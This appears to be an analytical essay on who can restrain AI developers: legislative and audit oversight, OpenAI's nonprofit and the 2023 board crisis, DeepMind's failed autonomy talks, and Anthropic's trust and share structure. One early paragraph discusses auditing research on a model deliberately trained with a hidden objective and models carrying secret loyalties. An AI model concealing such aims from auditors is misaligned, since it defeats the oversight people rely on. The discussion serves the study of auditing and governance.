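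Legislators can withhold money only from projects they know about. The US government kept part of the Manhattan Project's funding secret from Congress, the cabinet and the vice president. Overseeing a secret AI project would require a committee that includes opposition members and has security clearances, its own technical staff and regular access to the models. Courts need a plaintiff with a right to sue, evidence that the government can't withhold as a state secret, and enough time to act, because a ruling that comes after a year can compensate a company for an unlawful order but can't undo a seizure of power.

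An independent auditor needs to see the work and be able to stop it. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask that auditors be neither paid by the organisation nor answerable to it, and that every important decision be recorded before anyone acts on it. They would let a government classify a record's contents but never its existence. This rule suits a state project particularly well. Auditors also need time. OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but understood its significance only after an audit in July.

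It is unclear whether an audit could find a secret loyalty. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams discovered the aim. The fourth, which could only question the model and had no access to its internals or training data, did not. Someone hiding a loyalty would probably conceal it better than the researchers did. Auditors of a national project would need at least the model itself and its training records, which might be among the government's most closely guarded secrets. In the United States, the president can decide who gets clearance to see them.

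## Whether a nonprofit or trust can overrule founders and investors

Two of the leading private developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, each have a body meant to restrain the people who run the company. A nonprofit appoints OpenAI's board, and an independent trust elects most of Anthropic's. The board of OpenAI's nonprofit fired the company's chief executive in 2023, but he was reinstated within five days. Anthropic's trust is not known to have opposed the company's founders.

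### How OpenAI's nonprofit came to need investors

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. They announced pledges of $1 billion, but donors gave only about $130 million. Musk left the board in 2018 after a disagreement about who should control OpenAI and how to fund it. By then the remaining founders had concluded they would need billions of dollars for computing, far more than anyone was likely to donate.

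In March 2019 OpenAI, until then a nonprofit, created a company that could take investors' money. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and investors' returns were capped, at 100 times their investment for the first investors. A $10 million investment could therefore return at most $1 billion. If that stake came to be worth $3 billion, the other $2 billion would go to the nonprofit. The company warned investors to think of their money as something like a donation. Microsoft invested its first $1 billion a few months later.

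The cap protected the nonprofit's share if the company became enormously successful. Until they reached the cap, though, investors and employees with stakes in the company had the usual reasons to want it to grow quickly, and the nonprofit couldn't pay for the next model without them. In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, Gioino (2026) interviewed the Harvard law professor Jesse Fried about a paper he wrote with Idan Reiter. Fried says that nobody really chose this structure. The founders chose a nonprofit, then did the best they could once they needed money.

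### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. They had the legal right to do so. Microsoft, by far the largest investor, had no seat on the board and heard the news only minutes before the public did.

According to Gioino, nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft. Microsoft had offered to hire them, and it already had the computers and broad rights to use OpenAI's technology, so they could have continued much the same work there. Altman returned as chief executive five days after his dismissal. Of the four directors who had voted against him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board.

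When staff threaten to leave together, each person who seems likely to go can give the others more reason to follow. Suppose, with invented figures, that an employee's shares are worth $5 million if everybody stays and lose value in proportion to the number who leave, while Microsoft offers a package worth $3 million. If 20% of the staff go, staying is still worth $4 million. Once more than 40% seem likely to go, staying is worth less than Microsoft's offer, even to somebody who thinks the board was right. OpenAI's staff did have a lot of money at risk. Investors had been about to buy some of their shares at a company valuation of around $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt.

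Money probably wasn't the only reason. Many employees admired Altman, and the directors never fully explained to them what he had done. A law firm that later reviewed the episode concluded that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his dismissal. At a trial in 2026, former directors testified that Altman had misled them. If they had said so in detail at the time, with a permanent successor ready to take over, more of the staff might have accepted the decision.

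Fried thinks the board achieved the opposite of what it wanted. Altman is still in charge, and the directors who worried most about safety have gone, as have several leading safety researchers. This description is fair, but we can't tell from it how safe OpenAI would be if the board had done nothing, since the researchers might have left anyway. The episode is much better evidence for the narrower point that legal control of a developer gives little power if the staff can take their skills to a rival that already has the computers.

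### The attorneys general step in

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit company into a public benefit corporation in which the nonprofit would keep shares but give up control. Investors were pressing for a change. Those who had put in $6.6 billion that October could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. A $40 billion funding round that SoftBank led in 2025 could also shrink to $20 billion without a restructuring.

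OpenAI first had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in those states. In May 2025, after talks with both of them, it announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The restructuring went through that October and removed the cap on investors' profits. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company and the right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. In the earlier example, the investor whose stake had grown to $3 billion would now keep all of it.

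The investors therefore won most of what they wanted on income rights, while the attorneys general preserved the Foundation's control rights. In return for not opposing the deal, the attorneys general obtained several commitments:

- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not the shareholders' profits.
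- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model, even one that the company's own rules would allow.
- The chair of that committee can't be a director of the company, and within a year the Foundation had to have at least two directors who were not on the company's board.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general before it makes major changes to its governance, and it will stay in California.

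The second commitment goes further than the ordinary law of public benefit corporations, which lets directors weigh profit against the public purpose more or less as they like. An OpenAI director who approved a dangerous release because it would please investors would break a specific promise. But outsiders would have to find out why the director voted that way, and most release decisions involve both safety and money.

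The overlap between the boards is a bigger weakness. Gioino reports that nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board. If six of eight Foundation directors sat on both boards, they would be supervising themselves and could outvote the other two. Gioino also writes that Altman selected the current board. This is somewhat overstated. The new board came out of negotiations with the old one, and D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman, was one of its first members, but no one joined it expecting a conflict with Altman.

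Fried says the current directors are no more constrained than those of 2023 were, though he doubts they will do anything drastic. He means this as a warning to investors, who could not remove a future board that damaged the company. Somebody more worried about safety than about investors could take the same facts as a warning that the board is too friendly with management. The two fears could both be justified, since the first is about a future board and the second is about the current one.

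OpenAI also dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement during the restructuring. Fried thinks this matters little, because the Foundation has kept its veto and the attorneys general still require it to attend to safety.

Musk tried to undo the change in court, arguing that Altman and OpenAI had abandoned the charitable purpose he had donated to support. A federal jury ruled against him on 18 May 2026. Musk owns a competing developer, so he was not an ideal defender of the charity's interests. But the case brought out testimony from former directors that the public would probably not otherwise have heard.

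The next test may come when OpenAI sells shares to the public. On 8 June 2026 it said it had recently filed confidentially for a listing but had not decided on the timing and "it may be a while", according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Fried expects that if the Foundation's powers deter buyers, OpenAI may ask the attorneys general to loosen the 2025 agreement. They would then have to choose between the agreement and a listing that could raise a great deal of money for the Foundation's charitable work, since the Foundation is one of the largest shareholders.

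### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google's control

DeepMind's founders tried to get from Google the kind of independence that OpenAI's nonprofit had from the start. When Google bought the London laboratory in January 2014, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman got the company to promise not to put their technology to military use and to set up an ethics board. Google never published the names of the board's members.

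The founders then spent years negotiating for more autonomy. They eventually asked for the kind of legal structure that nonprofit groups use, arguing that a single company shouldn't control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks without agreeing. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined laboratory.

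Google owned all of DeepMind's shares and paid for its research. The laboratory had run up large debts to its parent company, which wrote off £1.1 billion of them in 2019. No attorney general could intervene, because DeepMind had never been a charity. The founders' one real threat was to leave, but few other employers at the time could have offered them nearly as much computing power. OpenAI's staff won with the same threat in 2023 because Microsoft was ready to hire them all.

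### Anthropic's trust as first designed

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and set up their company in 2021. They had more freedom than OpenAI to decide how to divide control because they did not have to adapt an existing charity. In 2023 they created the Long-Term Benefit Trust and gave it a special share, called Class T.

The lawyers who designed the trust for Anthropic described it in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trust would elect one of the company's five directors at first, then two, and finally a majority of three. The company would also give the trust advance notice of certain important actions. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the arrangements keep the five trustees from having a financial interest in the company, so that they can weigh the public's interests alongside the shareholders'.

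Under the 2023 design, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent, and the majority required would rise as the trust gained directors. Anthropic explained this as a precaution, because nobody had tried such a trust before. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not published the details or shown that the trust could do anything its shareholders disliked. If the required majority was low, or if a few large investors held most of the votes, the trust would have had little power over shareholders.

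Fried takes the opposite view of investors' power to end the trust. When Gioino interviewed him in June 2026, a supermajority of investors could still do so and remove the directors the trust had chosen. Fried called this the feature that made the arrangement workable. He argued that trustees who know investors can dismiss them will push the company in their preferred direction, but only so far.

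The trust used its new powers slowly. It elected its first director, Jay Kreps, the head of a software company, in May 2024, and its second, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, a year later. One of the original trustees, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, left in 2024 to work for the US government. More recently, Anthropic announced that Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank, had joined the trust. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety. Bernanke has dealt with a financial crisis and may be better than a machine learning researcher at recognising when a powerful institution is fooling itself, but he would need help to judge whether a particular model was safe.

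### Five classes of share

Anthropic rearranged its voting rights before it listed in November 2026. The table is based on the company's October registration statement and on reports about the final prospectus.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | None |
| F | A company belonging to seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the other three directors | None |
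| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |
| A | Public investors, the founders as individuals and others | The other 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes, the same as Class A |

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the trust had already gained the right in February to elect four directors. Its share of the board is therefore four-sevenths, close to the three-fifths planned in 2023. Zinner also notes that one of the four seats has an additional approval requirement. If someone else could keep rejecting the trust's candidates for that seat, the trust would have only three directors, the same number as the general vote elects.

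The main change since 2023 is the founders' Class F share. Ordinary shares with extra votes lose their majority after enough funding rounds, but this one can't, because its weight adjusts. If the Class A shares have *V* votes between them, the Class F share has

0.501*V* / 0.499 ≈ 1.004*V*.

With 10 billion Class A votes, the founders' share carries about 10.04 billion votes. If Anthropic sold another 2 billion Class A shares, the founders' share would carry about 12.05 billion. Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, by Zinner's account, and neither can vote on general matters.

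Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four of the seven can decide, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. The seven are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Benjamin Mann, who is often called a co-founder too, is not one of them. Libnanews' *Anthropic* reports that some decisions need more than a simple majority. If the founders can't agree, the Class F votes are generally split in proportion to the Class A votes. For example, if six founders remained and split evenly, and the Class A votes went 60% to 40%, the Class F votes would also divide 60% to 40%, and the outside investors would in effect decide the matter.

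The founders can keep control until fewer than three eligible founders have remained for 90 days in a row and a further 450 days have passed, about 18 months in total. Anthropic then takes back the share without payment. Other events, such as the dissolution of the founders' company, can also end their control. While three founders remain, two of them could control half the general vote. Once the share is gone, Class A shareholders elect the three remaining directors and the trust keeps its four. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

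The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts Anthropic's arrangement with that of SpaceX, where Elon Musk holds the power alone. Dividing control among seven people protects Anthropic against one founder's bad judgement, but less so against a mistake that all seven share, which may be more likely because they have worked together closely for years.

The founders also have much more money at stake than the trustees. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each founder held between 241 million and 246 million Class A shares at the end of September 2026, counting certain stock options. At the offer price of $83, each founder's shares are worth about $20 billion, so a safety decision that reduced the share price by 10% would cost each of them about $2 billion on paper. They have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which would reduce the personal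 loss to around $400 million. The pledge weakens the financial motive but doesn't remove it, and a founder might also dislike having less to give away.

### Who decides what

The table compares four decisions that would show who is really in charge.

| Decision | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissing the chief executive | The company's board, which the Foundation appoints | The board, of which the trust elects four members out of seven |
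| Selling the company | The board and the shareholders, with the attorneys general watching | The board and the shareholders, with 50.1% of the general vote in the founders' hands |
| Amending the charter | The board and the shareholders, within the limits of the 2025 agreement | The board and the shareholders, with separate conditions for the trust's rights |
| Removing the Foundation's directors or the trustees | The Foundation's own board, or a court if an attorney general asks | The trustees themselves, unless shareholders can override them |

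OpenAI's Foundation has a simpler way to dismiss a chief executive than Anthropic's trust does, because it can replace all of the company's directors if they refuse. Anthropic's trust can't dismiss Dario Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit explains, and has to work through the directors it elects. Amodei sits on the board himself, and his sister chairs it. If the three directors from the general vote opposed his dismissal, all four of the trust's directors would have to support it. Even if each was 80% likely to do so and decided independently, the chance of all four supporting it would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The trust could replace a reluctant director, but that would take time and reveal its plan.

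Either body could then face what OpenAI's board faced in 2023. Anthropic's founders have already left one employer together over a disagreement, and a rival would readily hire them. Anthropic's staff might be more willing than OpenAI's were to side with a trust that acted for safety, since many joined because they cared about it. But now that Anthropic has listed, they can sell their shares, so they have more to lose from a crisis.

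A sale of Anthropic would normally need approval from the board and then from shareholders with a majority of the votes. The trust's directors can block it at the board, and the founders can block it in the shareholder vote. An outsider who bought every Class A share would still have less than half the general vote and could not elect any director against the founders' wishes. Anthropic warned investors that its structure would make unwanted mergers and offers harder, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*.

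In February 2025, a group of investors led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the OpenAI nonprofit's controlling interest, and the board unanimously refused. But Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had publicly ridiculed the offer within hours, so the board did not overrule him by refusing it.

Amending a Delaware company's charter usually requires a board proposal and a majority of shareholders' votes. OpenAI's Foundation can keep an amendment from reaching a shareholder vote by appointing directors who will not propose it. At Anthropic, both the trust's directors and the founders can block most changes. Delaware law also normally gives a class of shares its own vote on an amendment that would take away its special rights, so the trust should be able to protect its Class T share. A charter can avoid that vote by stating from the beginning which events will end the rights.

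The nonprofit directors and trustees are the hardest people to remove. OpenAI's Foundation chooses its own directors, and no shareholder can vote them out. Anthropic's trustees also choose their own successors, by majority vote. They serve one-year terms with no limit on the number of terms, so a majority could probably remove a difficult colleague by declining to renew the appointment.

The trustees must notify the board's nominating committee before they appoint a new trustee, according to Zinner. Nasdaq normally requires such committees to be independent of management, but The Standard reports that Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls most of the board. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, on the committee. She has no known veto over new trustees, but the early notice gives her time to object.

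### Founders and employees against the trust

Mowshowitz claims that Anthropic's founders and employees can together overrule the trust. If he is right, the trust's four board seats depend on the people it is supposed to supervise.

The summary of share classes at the front of the prospectus is consistent with his claim but doesn't prove it. Anthropic says there that the trust "generally" has the power to elect and remove most of the directors, and that the founders' 50.1% doesn't apply to those seats. The founders therefore can't replace the trust's directors by an ordinary shareholder vote. The employees' Class E shares carry votes only on "certain limited matters". Employees who own Class A shares can already vote on general matters, so Anthropic would have little reason to create Class E unless it wanted employees' separate consent for something unusual. A change to the trust's powers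 is an obvious candidate, but the summary doesn't list the limited matters or say how large a majority they need. Libnanews reports only that the Class T share has its own conditions for amendment.

Founders and employees might be able to overrule a trust by reversing one decision, dismissing its directors or abolishing it. The trustees could tolerate an occasional reversal, but if founders and employees can abolish the trust, the trustees have to consider that before every serious disagreement.

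If Mowshowitz is right about the trust's powers, the people who work at Anthropic can now override it, whereas in Fried's description investors could. Anthropic's charter would then formalize roughly what happened at OpenAI in 2023, when the chief executive and nearly all the staff defeated the board by threatening to leave. A formal vote would be less chaotic, and it would give employees some power over the founders, who would need their support. The trust could resist Anthropic's investors indefinitely, but not founders and employees acting together.

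### A board that did say no

Neither OpenAI's Foundation nor Anthropic's trust is publicly known to have blocked a release, contract or sale that the company's managers wanted. The best-known case of such a body doing so is the independent board of Ben & Jerry's, which Unilever accepted when it bought the company in 2000. The board chose its own members and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 it announced, despite Unilever's objection, that it would not renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel.

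Boycotts, lawsuits and divestment by American states followed. In 2022 Unilever overrode the board by giving the Israeli company permanent rights to sell the ice cream there. It later spun off its whole ice cream business. Fried and Reiter use the term "the Ben & Jerry's risk" for the danger that guardians will hurt investors and defeat their own purpose.

Gioino reports that Unilever's market value fell by $20 billion to $26 billion in the months after the announcement. The board can't be responsible for all of that, because Unilever's shares also fell sharply in January 2022, when investors learned it had tried to buy GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business for £50 billion. The reversal of the licence decision is stronger evidence for Fried and Reiter's argument, because it shows that an owner with enough at stake may find a way around a board it has promised to respect.

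By their count, only three companies have ever given guardians of this kind power over investors: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Their narrow definition leaves out Novo Nordisk's foundation, which replaced much of that company's board in 2025. The company survived, but the foundation was trying to improve the business, which most investors also wanted.

Two former OpenAI leaders don't seem to have been persuaded by their experience of nonprofit control. Sutskever, who voted to dismiss Altman, and Mira Murati, who briefly replaced him, have each since founded an AI company, and neither gave an outside body the power to overrule founders and investors. They may have thought this power dangerous, or may only have found it easier to raise money without it.

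Fried defends a limited trust by arguing that it will rarely need to use its powers, because managers will take its views into account and trustees will back off when investors are determined. Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's Foundation may well work this way today. But outsiders can't distinguish a trust whose quiet advice prevents a dangerous release from one that approves whatever the managers propose. Rosenbacke and colleagues' test for a power to stop a system is whether somebody has used it or tried it under observation. By that test, the Foundation's veto over new models and the trust's four votes on Anthropic's board are still unproven.
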